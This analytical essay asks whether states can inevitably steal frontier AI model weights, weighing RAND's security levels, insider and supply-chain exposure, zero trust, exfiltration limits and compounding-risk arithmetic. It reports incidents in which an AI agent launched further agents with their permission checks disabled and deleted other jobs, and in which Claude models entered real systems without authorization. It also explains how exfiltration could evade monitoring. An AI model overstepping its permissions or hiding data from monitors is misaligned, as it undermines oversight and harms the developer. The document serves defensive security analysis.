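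Anne Neuberger's call to make the companies do more supports none of the four claims. Before she was deputy national security adviser, she led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and computer networks. That job would have given her a good idea of what a state can do to a target, and she still thought that companies should spend more on defence. She did not say how much safer this would make the weights.

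### Who makes the strong claim

The LessWrong sceptic and some of the experts RAND interviewed defend the strong claim. Other interviewees thought SL3 measures might already be enough.

The table sorts the statements by what the words support, which is sometimes less than their tone suggests.

| Speaker | Date | Claim supported | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Conditional: one company cannot promise the strongest protection while its rivals race ahead | Rules for the whole industry; research on security |
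| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Conditional | Better company security now, then close work with the government |
| Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert | 2024 | Capability, even against the best private defences | Something close to a government project |
| Former member of Anthropic's security team | February 2024 | Capability, conditional and at-least-one | A partnership between companies and government |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Conditional | New engineering, with government incentives and testing |
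| Rosen | December 2026 | Capability, against present defences | Isolated systems and classified help |
| Neuberger | December 2026 | None of the four | Compulsory improvements |
| Some of RAND's interviewees | 2024 | Strong | Not reported |
| The LessWrong sceptic | Undated | Strong, and conditional | Preparing for what follows a theft |

The people with the most detailed proposals mostly reject the strong claim, but their views are not fully independent, because many of them draw on RAND's work. Anthropic quotes RAND, Thiergart and Rosen use its scale, and Aschenbrenner recommends its study as the best public resource. The speaker from Anthropic's former security team had read RAND's interim report and discussed the subject with its authors. If RAND has misjudged what SL5 would take, most of them will have made the same mistake.

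Pessimists may also be underrepresented among those who speak publicly. People who think defence is hopeless have little reason to join a task force on SL5 or give a talk about improving security, and officials who know of successful thefts may be unable to mention them. We cannot use RAND's interviews to correct for this without a count of how many experts held each view. Measuring how common it is to think a top state cannot be stopped would require asking a broad group of experts to estimate the chance of theft at each security level over a fixed period.

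### The disagreement about cost

The speakers who reject the strong claim do not agree on a defence that a company could work under. Aschenbrenner called for isolated data centres, including those that serve customers, with researchers working in secure government-style rooms under strict vetting, constant monitoring and rigid separation of information. Thiergart thinks that the AI industry cannot work under several of these measures. If both are right, no company can protect its weights and remain at the frontier. In practice, the conditional claim would then be almost as bleak as the strong one, at least until a government changed the conditions for everyone.

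Thiergart proposes designing different protections that would do the same job with less disruption. Aschenbrenner proposes that the government impose the burden on all American developers, so that none of them falls behind another. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations work in a similar way, but they also depend on developers in other countries. None of these proposals was backed by a working SL5 system when it was made.

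By their own estimates, even people who think SL5 is achievable expect a gap of a year or more in which developers have models worth a top-priority operation but no defence designed to stop one. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work needed to happen within one to two years, or by about the middle of 2027. Her task force's three-year target ends in the middle of 2028, and RAND's rough estimate of five years from 2024 gives 2029.

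## The argument from exposure: many systems, many people, fast work and outside suppliers

The first four premises of the argument for inevitable theft, about systems, people, speed and suppliers, describe AI companies fairly accurately. But a thief who gets into a company still has to reach the weights, and these premises prove less if that second step is hard.

### Thirty-eight methods of attack

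RAND sorted 38 methods of attack into nine categories. It included a method if it found a case in which the method had worked, or if enough of its experts considered it realistic. Attackers have used the vast majority of the methods against real targets.

The table gives one example from each category. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it guards against, so that level roughly indicates who could carry out the attack.

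| Category | Example | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a known flaw in software that the company has not updated | Amateurs with ready-made tools (OC1) and above |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | OC1 and above |
| Undermining access controls | Breaking a widely used encryption method | A few of the most capable states |
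| Bypassing security altogether | Finding a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the file | OC2 and above |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model | Uncertain, as most of the experts agreed |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up signals that a computer gives off as it works | Mainly states (OC4 and above) |
| Physical access | Planting a device in an office | OC3 and above, though one such device, a cable, costs only $180 |
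| Supply chain | Getting in through a company that provides a service | OC2 and above |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | OC3 and above |

A defence against one of these methods often does nothing against another. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, and careful vetting won't protect a spare copy left on a badly secured server.

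Software flaws alone give a state many possible ways in. According to RAND, people reported almost 30,000 critical flaws in software products over about a decade. In an earlier RAND study, half of the zero-days stayed hidden from outsiders for at least five years after an attacker's developers found them. Chinese law, as RAND describes it, requires people who discover such flaws to tell the state before they tell the software's maker. An attacker with 50 zero-days can use some of them to disable the monitoring software and extra layers of defence that would stop an attacker with only two.

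But the number of methods is a poor measure of how exposed the weights are. Each method has worked against some target at some time, but any given developer may not be vulnerable to all 38. More importantly, most of a company's systems have no access to the weights. A spy who can read the marketing department's email has breached the company but is still far from being able to copy the weights.

RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding a particular bug is only a detail. RAND uses the remark to argue for making the surface smaller, although it sounds like support for the premise. At SL3, people and programs can reach the weights only through simple, restricted software. At SL4, what remains exposed should be small enough for the security team to check thoroughly, often by hand.

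How far a developer can reduce the exposure of its weights depends on what it does with the model. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on large trained models, the company's own use, service to customers, and use on another organisation's premises. A finished model that only answers questions could sit behind a very narrow interface. A model in training is harder to confine, because many programs have to read and change its weights.

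### People who work there and people who can copy the file

OpenAI and Anthropic each have thousands of employees, and many more people work for them indirectly. According to The Next Web, between May 2025 and April 2026 roughly 50,000 people at outside firms had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and judge their answers. With this many people involved, defence looks hopeless, because a spy agency needs only one of them.

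Most of these people can use a model but cannot open the file that contains it. A smaller group works with the systems that process weights, and an even smaller one could copy the whole file out of the company. Anthropic does not publish enough for outsiders to know how large these groups are. Its ASL-3 protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access, which would include an ordinary engineer with the right job.

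RAND's list of ways a state can use an insider includes bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired and pressuring the organisation itself. An intelligence service can also threaten relatives who live under its control, or wait years for a recruit to reach a useful position. The experts disagreed about much else, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

The employee doesn't have to cooperate. An attacker who controls an employee's computer or login looks like that employee to the company's systems. RAND describes how intruders got into LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, through an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. They recorded the password as the employee typed it and used it to reach sensitive company material.

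RAND was particularly worried about emergency access. Some of its interviewees said that even in systems with many layers of defence, a few people in operations or legal departments might be able to obtain all the relevant encryption keys, for use in a crisis or to meet a legal demand. Some of these people have little technical training, and anyone who deceives one of them could get past most of the other defences.

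The best answer to this argument is that a state that recruits an employee gains only the powers the company has given that employee. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its weights, admits only approved devices to the systems that hold them and limits how quickly data can leave. A recruited engineer would therefore also need an accomplice, a careless colleague or a technical flaw to steal the weights. But an insider who cannot copy them can still do harm by telling a foreign service how the monitoring works.

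RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure without a drastic cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's compromise is the restrictive software that SL3 requires, which would let hundreds of researchers keep working with a model that few people could copy.

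Some people still have to maintain the machines and the restrictive software. The smaller this group is, the more obvious its members are as targets. At SL5, RAND therefore adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, and requires supervision for everyone who enters the area where the weights are kept.

### Work that changes faster than anyone can check it

A security review covers a system as it was on the day of the review. The next week, the developer may train a new version of the model, start using a new cluster (a large group of connected machines) or replace some software. Any of these changes can create another copy of the weights or open a connection that nobody has checked.

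AI speeds up the changes. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its main products and systems. People cannot review all of it as carefully as they could review code that colleagues wrote by hand. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that most employees who used its coding tool let it change files and run simple commands without asking them. Staff usually saw other commands before they ran, but Anthropic thought this check was weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. Staff had grown less cautious because almost everything they reviewed was harmless.

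*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents. One of the agents then deleted a large number of other computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared.

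Another failure lasted eleven months. A setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, along with the record-keeping that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic missed the failure in its February 2026 risk report because it had not considered these platforms a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

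Neither failure exposed any weights, and neglect contributed at least as much as speed to the second. Both are still good evidence for the premise, because a company that publishes long reports on its own risks was wrong about which of its safeguards were working.

A developer doesn't have to change all its software at the same speed, though. The software that controls access to the weights could change rarely and only after a thorough review, while the rest of the company's code changes every hour. Automated checks can also keep up with rapid work better than people can. RAND's SL3 measures include enforcing security rules through code and frequently comparing machines with an approved configuration. AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, as ekr (2026) notes in a draft on AI security policy. But Anthropic (2026) warned in its September threat report that AI lets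 attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources.

This answer is weakest for training and research. RAND believes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to all its weights, but some experiments do, and the code for them changes constantly. A developer could require researchers to try ideas on small models first and wait for a review before using the large one. That would be safer, but it would slow down the people a frontier developer most wants to work quickly.

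### Cloud hosts, chip makers, contractors and evaluators

Customers can use Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a cloud company runs a model in its own data centres, the weights have to be there, so their safety depends partly on that company's buildings, administrators and software. Other suppliers provide the chips, the servers and the free software that programmers build on.

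Attackers can get in through a supplier that has nothing to do with computing. Those who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network. RAND says a developer at SL3 should monitor and secure its entire supply chain, including the air conditioners.

Anthropic reportedly expects this exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity at suppliers whose security varies. Each new site brings more staff and equipment that the company has to check before it can safely send weights there. A developer short of computing power will be tempted to use the machines before finishing those checks. The premise about outside suppliers may therefore become more accurate over the next few years, even if Anthropic's own offices become safer.

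Outside suppliers can also improve security, since a large cloud company may protect its data centres better than an AI company could. RAND notes that organisations gain many protections by using modern cloud providers, and that those with little to spend on security are more likely to add flaws than remove them if they build their own tools. Bringing everything in-house could therefore make a developer less secure, at least at first.

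Suppliers also differ in what they can access, as the contractor incident of April 2026 illustrates. Data-labelling workers got a key to Anthropic's models that worked for several weeks, and they used it for purposes outside their assigned work. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, which was running at the time without the usual filters against biological weapons. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, but it learned about the incident from an outside tip.

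The workers did not reach customer data, Anthropic's core networks or the weights. Their key worked through the contractors' systems, which could send requests to the models. This is some evidence that a developer can have careless suppliers and still keep its weights, but it is not strong evidence. No published account suggests that the workers were trying to steal the weights, and they were not a state's best hackers.

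The same incident also shows how easily a state could have got someone into a similar position. Outside firms vetted these workers, and Anthropic admitted that many of the firms could not have screened out people seeking to make known chemical or biological weapons. It wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026. A state's agent in such a job could have used the models and perhaps looked for further flaws, but would still have needed a route from the labelling platform to the weights.

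Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, usually need only to send requests to the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a mistake in the set-up of a third party's test environment gave Claude models access to the internet, where they got into real computer systems without permission. The mistake didn't give outsiders access to the weights, but it occurred in a system that Anthropic did not run.

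Chip makers are the hardest suppliers to do without. All the software meant to protect the weights runs on processors, so a flaw in a processor could undermine that protection. Confidential computing could let a developer trust its cloud host less, but the developer would then have to trust the chip maker more.

### One way in or one mistake

People in computer security often say that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. BISI, a British research institute, repeats the idea in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. All four premises rely on it. If each extra system, employee, software change and supplier might introduce the one flaw an attacker needs, a large company seems bound to lose.

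The saying fairly describes breaking in. But to steal the weights, a thief must also gain wider access, reach the machines that hold the file, get permission to read it, gather a complete copy and send terabytes of data out of the company. Security specialists call such a series of steps a kill chain.

Seen this way, the advantage can shift to the defender, who needs to catch the thief in time at only one step. Suppose a theft takes six steps and the thief has an 80% chance of getting through each one undetected. If the chances are independent, the thief has a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance of completing all six. With a 95% chance at each step, the figure is about 74%, and with a 99% chance it is about 94%. The need to complete several steps therefore helps a company with reasonably good detection far more than one that barely monitors its systems.

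The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A flaw in the monitoring software could hide all six, and a recruited administrator might be able to skip several. This is why the security layers that RAND asks for, up to eight at SL5, have to be independent. Eight layers that all rely on the same administrator or chip might give little more protection than one.

Catching a thief also requires someone to look in the right place and act before the copy is complete. The contractors' key worked for weeks before the outside tip came in. The damage exposed the agent that deleted the computing jobs, but copying weights causes no such damage. A thief who fails at one step can often try again by another route.

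Defenders may have their best chance at the last step, sending the weights out, because the file is so large. Suppose the machines at one site send customers 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second. If a device limited all outgoing data to that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 29 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. Somebody would notice, because customers would receive nothing during that time.

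Real sites need a higher limit than this, because pictures and video take up much more data than text and the developer has to move new weights between sites. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use.

### What a developer could give up

A model in use has to run on a connected machine, and people have to maintain that machine and make its chips. No amount of money or patience can remove these exposures while the model is in use.

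Most of the other exposures come from developers' choices. A developer decides how many employees can copy the weights, how many cloud companies hold them, how soon a new cluster receives them and whether AI agents may work unsupervised on sensitive machines. Some of these choices would be easy to change. People who label data rarely need access to a company's most capable model outside their assigned tasks, and Anthropic closed the contractors' route the day it learned of it.

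RAND's higher levels ask for much more. The table lists some of the measures, with the likely price of each in the last column.

| Measure | Level | What the developer would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines with the weights | SL4 | Quick transfers of new models between sites |
| Security audits of the code in all hardware | SL4 | The freedom to buy whatever chips and servers are available soonest |
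| Preventing leaks takes priority over the company's other goals | SL4 | Launch dates, whenever the security team objects |
| Supervised access for everyone | SL5 | Time, because nobody can work on the machines alone |
| No outside devices on the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault | SL5 | Fast repairs, and so some hours or days of service |
| Software and hardware only from the developer or an extremely reliable source | SL5 | Most ready-made tools and many suppliers |

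According to RAND, SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how far a developer at SL4 would fall behind a rival at SL3. Anthropic says it left capable states out of ASL-3 because stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This describes the company's security investments so far and leaves open what more spending could do.

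With today's equipment, money and discipline may not be enough to protect models that serve customers. RAND wrote that developers needed more research and development to run a public service at SL5. It recommended adapting the sealed devices that banks and other organisations use to guard encryption keys. Such a device uses a key on request but never releases it. A version for AI would hold the weights and return only the model's answers, so an intruder who controlled the surrounding computers would still have to break into the device to get the weights.

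## What "assume breach" means and does not mean

A developer that limits how fast data can leave its machines has accepted that a thief may get inside. Security engineers call this approach "assume breach", which means designing a system to protect its most valuable assets even when an intruder is already in it. The phrase can sound like an admission that theft is certain, and some of the official statements behind it sound even more like one.

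### Early statements, 2009 to 2016

Microsoft dates its Assume Breach strategy to 2009. According to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, John Walton, whose staff carried out the strategy, said that the company had been spending most of its security money on preventing break-ins and that he needed to rethink what to do after one. His staff first talked through imaginary attacks, then set a "red team" of attackers against a "blue team" of defenders. They measured how long the red team took to reach "the secrets", which they could do only because breaking in and reaching the secrets are separate events.

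The National Security Agency (NSA) both spies and protects secret US government networks. On 16 December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who ran the protective side, told a public forum that "we have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in". According to a wire story carried by Fox News, she also said there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more". Rash (2010) commented the next day in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that this was hardly a revelation, because good security already assumed breaches and aimed to minimise them.

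Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, went much further at the same forum. He said that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that every important one had intruders able to "bleed all the information at will". He was claiming that intruders could take the data, not just break in. If McConnell was right, ordinary defences in 2010 did not stop capable spies from taking what they wanted, which is good evidence for the conditional claim. But he was describing systems as they were at the time, Fox News gives no details of the inspection, and by then he ran the intelligence business of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that may have had something to gain from the alarm.

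The best-known line came from Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, at the RSA security conference on 1 March 2012. He said there were only two types of companies, "those that have been hacked, and those that will be", as the Associated Press reported in *FBI director* (2012). Mueller was trying to persuade companies to report attacks instead of hiding them. eWeek's *FBI Director* (2012) quotes him as saying that a "code of silence" would not serve anyone in the long run. His line about hacked companies gives no time frame and covers any successful attack, even one that takes only a single employee's password.

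Microsoft described its exercises publicly in *Red Teaming* (2014). In *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, Shinder (2016) suggested that customers consider moving resources from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to breaches of their "high-value assets". This advice suggests that Shinder did not think those assets were already lost.

### Zero trust

Older company networks checked people at the edge and mostly trusted whatever was inside. An intruder who got past the edge could then move easily from machine to machine, which security specialists call lateral movement. Zero trust removes this automatic trust by checking who is making each request for a file or program, and from which device, even if the request comes from inside the company's building.

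In *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2020, Rose, Borchert and colleagues tell organisations to assume that an attacker is present and to treat their own network as no more trustworthy than anyone else's. The stated aims are to prevent data breaches and limit lateral movement.

The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) has the wording that best suits the view that theft is inevitable. It describes zero trust as a model that "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred" and therefore should constantly limit access and look for suspicious activity. The NSA tells designers to work "from the inside out", protecting the most critical data first and then securing every path to it.

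In one example from the guidance, the attacker is a malicious employee or has taken over an employee's device. On a traditional network, this attacker explores, gains more privileges and compromises "vast stores of data". On a zero-trust network, the attacker can still log in as the employee but can reach only what that employee's role allows, while monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour. So although the NSA calls a breach inevitable, it also describes one in which "damage is limited".

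### How a design rule turns into a forecast

The misreading goes like this:

1. Engineers should plan as if an intruder is inside.
2. An intruder is inside, or soon will be.
3. An intruder who is inside can reach everything.
4. A determined state will therefore take the weights.

"Assume breach" means planning as if an intruder is inside. This can be good advice even when an intrusion is unlikely, just as shipbuilders divide a hull into watertight compartments without expecting most ships to hit something. We therefore can't infer from the advice alone how likely a break-in is.

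"An intruder is inside, or soon will be" is a forecast, and probably a good one for a large company that a top intelligence service has targeted. The NSA says that criminals and states get through network perimeters "with regularity", and the four premises about exposure also support the forecast. The forecast in turn supports the capability claim, because a state has to get into the network to steal the file over it.

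The argument fails because an attacker who is inside a system cannot necessarily reach everything in it. Engineers adopted the "assume breach" rule so that a breach of one part need not lead to the loss of the whole. Shinder, in *Lessons Learned*, describes the aim as containing a breach "before the attacker can do damage or steal data". A company that follows the rule badly may still lose everything, but bad design would be the cause.

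The doctrine has weaknesses when the asset is a weights file. Walton's goals included recovering from leaks and tampering, and the NSA also wants defenders to be ready to recover quickly. But a developer cannot cancel a copied model the way a bank cancels stolen card numbers, so it has to stop the thief before the copy is complete. Plunkett said the NSA thought in terms of keeping systems available and intact rather than "secure", but a system can remain available and intact while a spy copies a file from it.

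She also said that the most sophisticated adversaries would "go unnoticed on our networks". If so, a defence that relies on noticing intruders is weakest against the attackers who matter here. Rose and colleagues claim only that zero trust can reduce risk and protect against "common threats", and they list attackers' response to it as a gap in knowledge. Zero trust therefore doesn't refute the strong claim. It can help a developer make theft harder after a break-in, and how much harder depends on the obstacles between the intruder and the file.

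### From an employee's laptop to the weights

Suppose an intruder has taken control of an engineer's laptop at a developer that uses the ten controls Anthropic listed in its February 2026 risk report. The table sorts the controls by the step of the theft they obstruct, and the last column gives ways a capable thief might still succeed.

| What the thief must do next | Controls in the way | What might still work |
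|---|---|---|
| Work from the laptop with the engineer's login | Only approved software runs; staff log in with physical security keys; powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour | Misusing approved software, or a zero-day in it |
| Reach the systems that hold the weights | Separate networks; only approved devices can log in; sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved locations | Working through a device that already has access |
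| Get permission to read the weights | A second employee must approve | A careless or recruited colleague |
| Send the copy out | Limits on outgoing data; a block on saving weights to outside cloud storage | A route the limits don't cover, or a slow leak |
| Avoid notice throughout | Central records with automatic alerts for unusual activity | Imitating normal work, or disabling the records |

Much depends on where the thief starts. An engineer who works on the weights every day already has an approved device and a reason to be on the right network. As Rose and colleagues point out, an attacker with valid credentials for an account can still reach whatever that account is allowed to use, so accounts with access to the desired data become the main targets.

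Anthropic describes most of these controls modestly. It says, for example, that the second approval makes it "harder" for a single compromised person or account to give an attacker access. Anthropic withheld part of its description of the approval system for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the system is. The company doesn't claim that the ten controls together would stop a state that targets it.

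Automatic alerts help only if someone acts on them. Anthropic reports that an AI supervisor monitoring employees' use of its coding tool flagged roughly 10,000 items a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher reviewed summaries of the rest along with about 20 full transcripts. This system looks for misbehaving AI, not spies, but security staff who watch for intruders have a similar problem, and a patient thief would try to make the theft look like a false alarm.

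### Getting two terabytes out

At one gigabit per second, a thief needs about 4.4 hours to send a two-terabyte file (16 trillion bits), so the transfer could finish in one night. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days. Advances in model compression shorten these times.

The limit has to apply to the whole site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. With our two-terabyte file, each server would send 200 megabytes. If every server had its own limit of 10 megabits per second, the theft would take less than three minutes.

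A developer that sells access to a popular model can't refuse to send data to unknown addresses, as zero-trust systems normally do, because it has to answer customers all over the world on machines it doesn't control. According to Rinberg and colleagues, providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to an accomplice posing as a customer.

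The proposed defence uses a separate, trusted machine to rerun a model's requests and check whether it gets nearly the same answers. This is possible because a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a known value, the seed, which the trusted machine can reuse. The match is never perfect because computers differ slightly, so a thief can hide a little data in the remaining variation. Hiding more would change the answers enough for the check to detect it.

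In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%. For a one-terabyte model at a site that sends about a terabyte a day, that would lengthen an undetected theft from about a day to more than 200 days. Our two-terabyte file would take more than 400 days, by which time the model might not be worth much. A thief could go faster, but would risk detection.

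The tests covered models much smaller than those at the frontier, and one of the researchers works at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. The method also protects only one route for stealing weights. Rinberg and colleagues note that thieves could also steal backups or break into the systems where engineers develop models. Still, the method shows that a developer can serve customers without leaving the whole connection open to a thief. Rinberg and colleagues present it mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4 that also provides a basis for SL5.

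### How much a chain of defences helps

Suppose a state is certain to get in and then faces the first four steps in the table, with a 30% chance of completing each before the developer stops it. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published measured rates for attacks on a frontier developer. If the steps are independent, one attempt has a 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, chance of success. Twenty independent attempts have about a 15% chance of at least one success.

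So a developer can expect a break-in with certainty and still have an 85% chance of keeping its weights through twenty attempts.

That result depends on each step having a low chance of success and on the steps being independent. If one stolen administrator identity gets the thief through all four steps, and the thief has a 30% chance of stealing it, the chance of success per attempt returns to 30%, as if there were only one step. The table also gives a milder case, in which the thief has only a 5% chance of obtaining such an identity and otherwise has to complete the four steps.

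| Illustration | One attempt | Twenty independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate steps at 30% each | 0.8% | 15% |
| 5% chance of an identity that opens everything, otherwise four steps | 5.8% | 70% |
| 30% chance of an identity that opens everything | 30% | 99.9% |

Even the 5% shortcut makes a single attempt about seven times as likely to succeed. Removing the shortcut would help a developer more than adding a fifth barrier that the same administrator could open.

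Zero trust can create such a shortcut, because central software decides who may reach what. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises this software could approve access that it would otherwise refuse, and that an administrator who can edit the rules could make unapproved changes. They also warn that software agents that manage security may log in with weaker checks than people do, and that an attacker might trick these agents into misusing their powers. They recommend logging every rule change for audit. An audit may come too late if a thief needs only a few hours to steal the weights, so the developer would also have to ensure that no single administrator can switch off the second approval or raise the limit on outgoing data.

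## How small risks add up over people, copies and years

Small risks add up over employees, copies of the file and years, just as they do over repeated attempts. Each employee is very unlikely to help a spy, but a large developer has thousands of them. The weights are also stored in several data centres, and one could be breached even though each may be fairly safe. If nobody steals the weights this year, somebody still could next year. This argument for inevitability requires little knowledge of a company's security.

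### The formula

Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of stealing the weights for a state in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *p*. If the people act independently, we find the chance that none of them does by multiplying 1 − *p* by itself *n* times, which gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them steals the weights is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

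If 2,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If only 50 people have access, it is about 5%.

Risk compounds over years in the same way, as it did for state-proof security. If the yearly risk is a constant *r*, the chance of a theft within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. For the company with 50 people, the 5% yearly risk grows to 22% over five years. For the company with 2,000, theft within five years is almost certain.

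We can also write this with a constant rate of loss, *h*, the average number of thefts expected per year. The chance of at least one theft in *t* years is then 1 − e⁻ʰᵗ, where e is about 2.718. For 2,000 people at 0.1% each, *h* is 2, and for 50 people it is 0.05. The answers are almost the same as before, but this version makes it easier to see that, for a given *p*, the risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Giving 2,000 people access for one year is as risky as giving 50 people access for 40 years.

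Cutting access from 2,000 people to 50 would reduce the expected number of thefts as much as making each person 40 times less likely to steal the weights, and it would probably be much easier. RAND lists such a cut among the steps AI companies can take right away.

Extra copies of the weights also add risk. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a year. The yearly risk is about 4% with two sites and 18% with ten. Over five years, it rises to about 18% with two sites and 64% with ten.

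### How long can a large group keep a secret?

All these results depend on *p*, and the 0.1% and 2% above are invented. Grimes (2016) tried to estimate a similar number for conspiracies in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in PLOS ONE. He used nearly the same formula to work out how long a group of a given size could keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed too many people to stay hidden.

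Grimes studied three real secrets that eventually came out. PRISM was an NSA internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the Tuskegee experiment, US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The third case was a scandal over unscientific forensic tests at the FBI. For each, Grimes estimated how many people were involved and how long the secret lasted. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the smallest leak rate per person consistent with that assumption.

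| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that a group could have at most 2,531 members to keep its risk of exposure below 5% over five years, or 1,257 over ten years. He estimated that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than four years.

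Critics soon found a mistake in Grimes's equations for shrinking groups. On the journal's website, a reader called nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the calculated chance that the secret had already come out went down as members of the group died, although a secret that is out cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations. His main conclusions survived because they assumed groups of constant size.

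The problems with the data are harder to fix. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had only three cases and had guessed the number of people in each. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only tens or hundreds of them knew about the programme. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Richard Tol also thought there were too few cases to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled Grimes's paper, replied that three estimates were better than none.

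Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that never did. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who revealed the three secrets were not conspirators. Hagen thinks Grimes could reply that they at least worked inside the institutions. But the number of people who could discover a secret has little to do with the size of the institution. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals, where people outside the institutions could read them.

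Counting too many people makes the leak rate look too low, while leaving out secrets that lasted makes it look too high. Grimes acknowledged both problems. He chose high headcounts to get a minimum estimate, and he thought the true rate was probably much higher.

The main limitation here is that Grimes's cases are exposures to the public, not thefts by states. Snowden wanted the world to know about PRISM. If a foreign spy inside the NSA had quietly told their own government about it, the programme would still have counted as secret. Revealing that a surveillance programme exists is also much easier than copying terabytes of weights past a company's controls. We can therefore infer little from Grimes's rates about how often an employee would steal weights for a state.

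### How often do people with access to secrets spy?

A more relevant figure is the share of people with security clearances (official permission to see secret information) who have become spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a US Defense Department research centre, covers 209 Americans known to have committed espionage or related offences. Of these, 67 began between 1990 and 2015, and 37 of the 67 held a clearance when they started, or about 1.4 cleared people a year.

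About 4.25 million people held clearances in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. If the number was similar throughout the period, roughly one cleared person in 3 million became a known spy each year. But some people with clearances are not using them. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) reports that only 2.9 million of the 4.2 million people eligible in 2019 had active access. With the smaller number, the rate is about one in 2 million. For people with Top Secret clearances, it is about one in 1.4 million.

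The invented 0.1% is about 3,000 times the first of these rates. But the true rate must be higher, because some spies are never caught and others take decades to catch. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and the public did not learn about her until 2013. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has uncovered or made public. If there were 100 spies with clearances for every known one, the yearly rate would be about one in 30,000.

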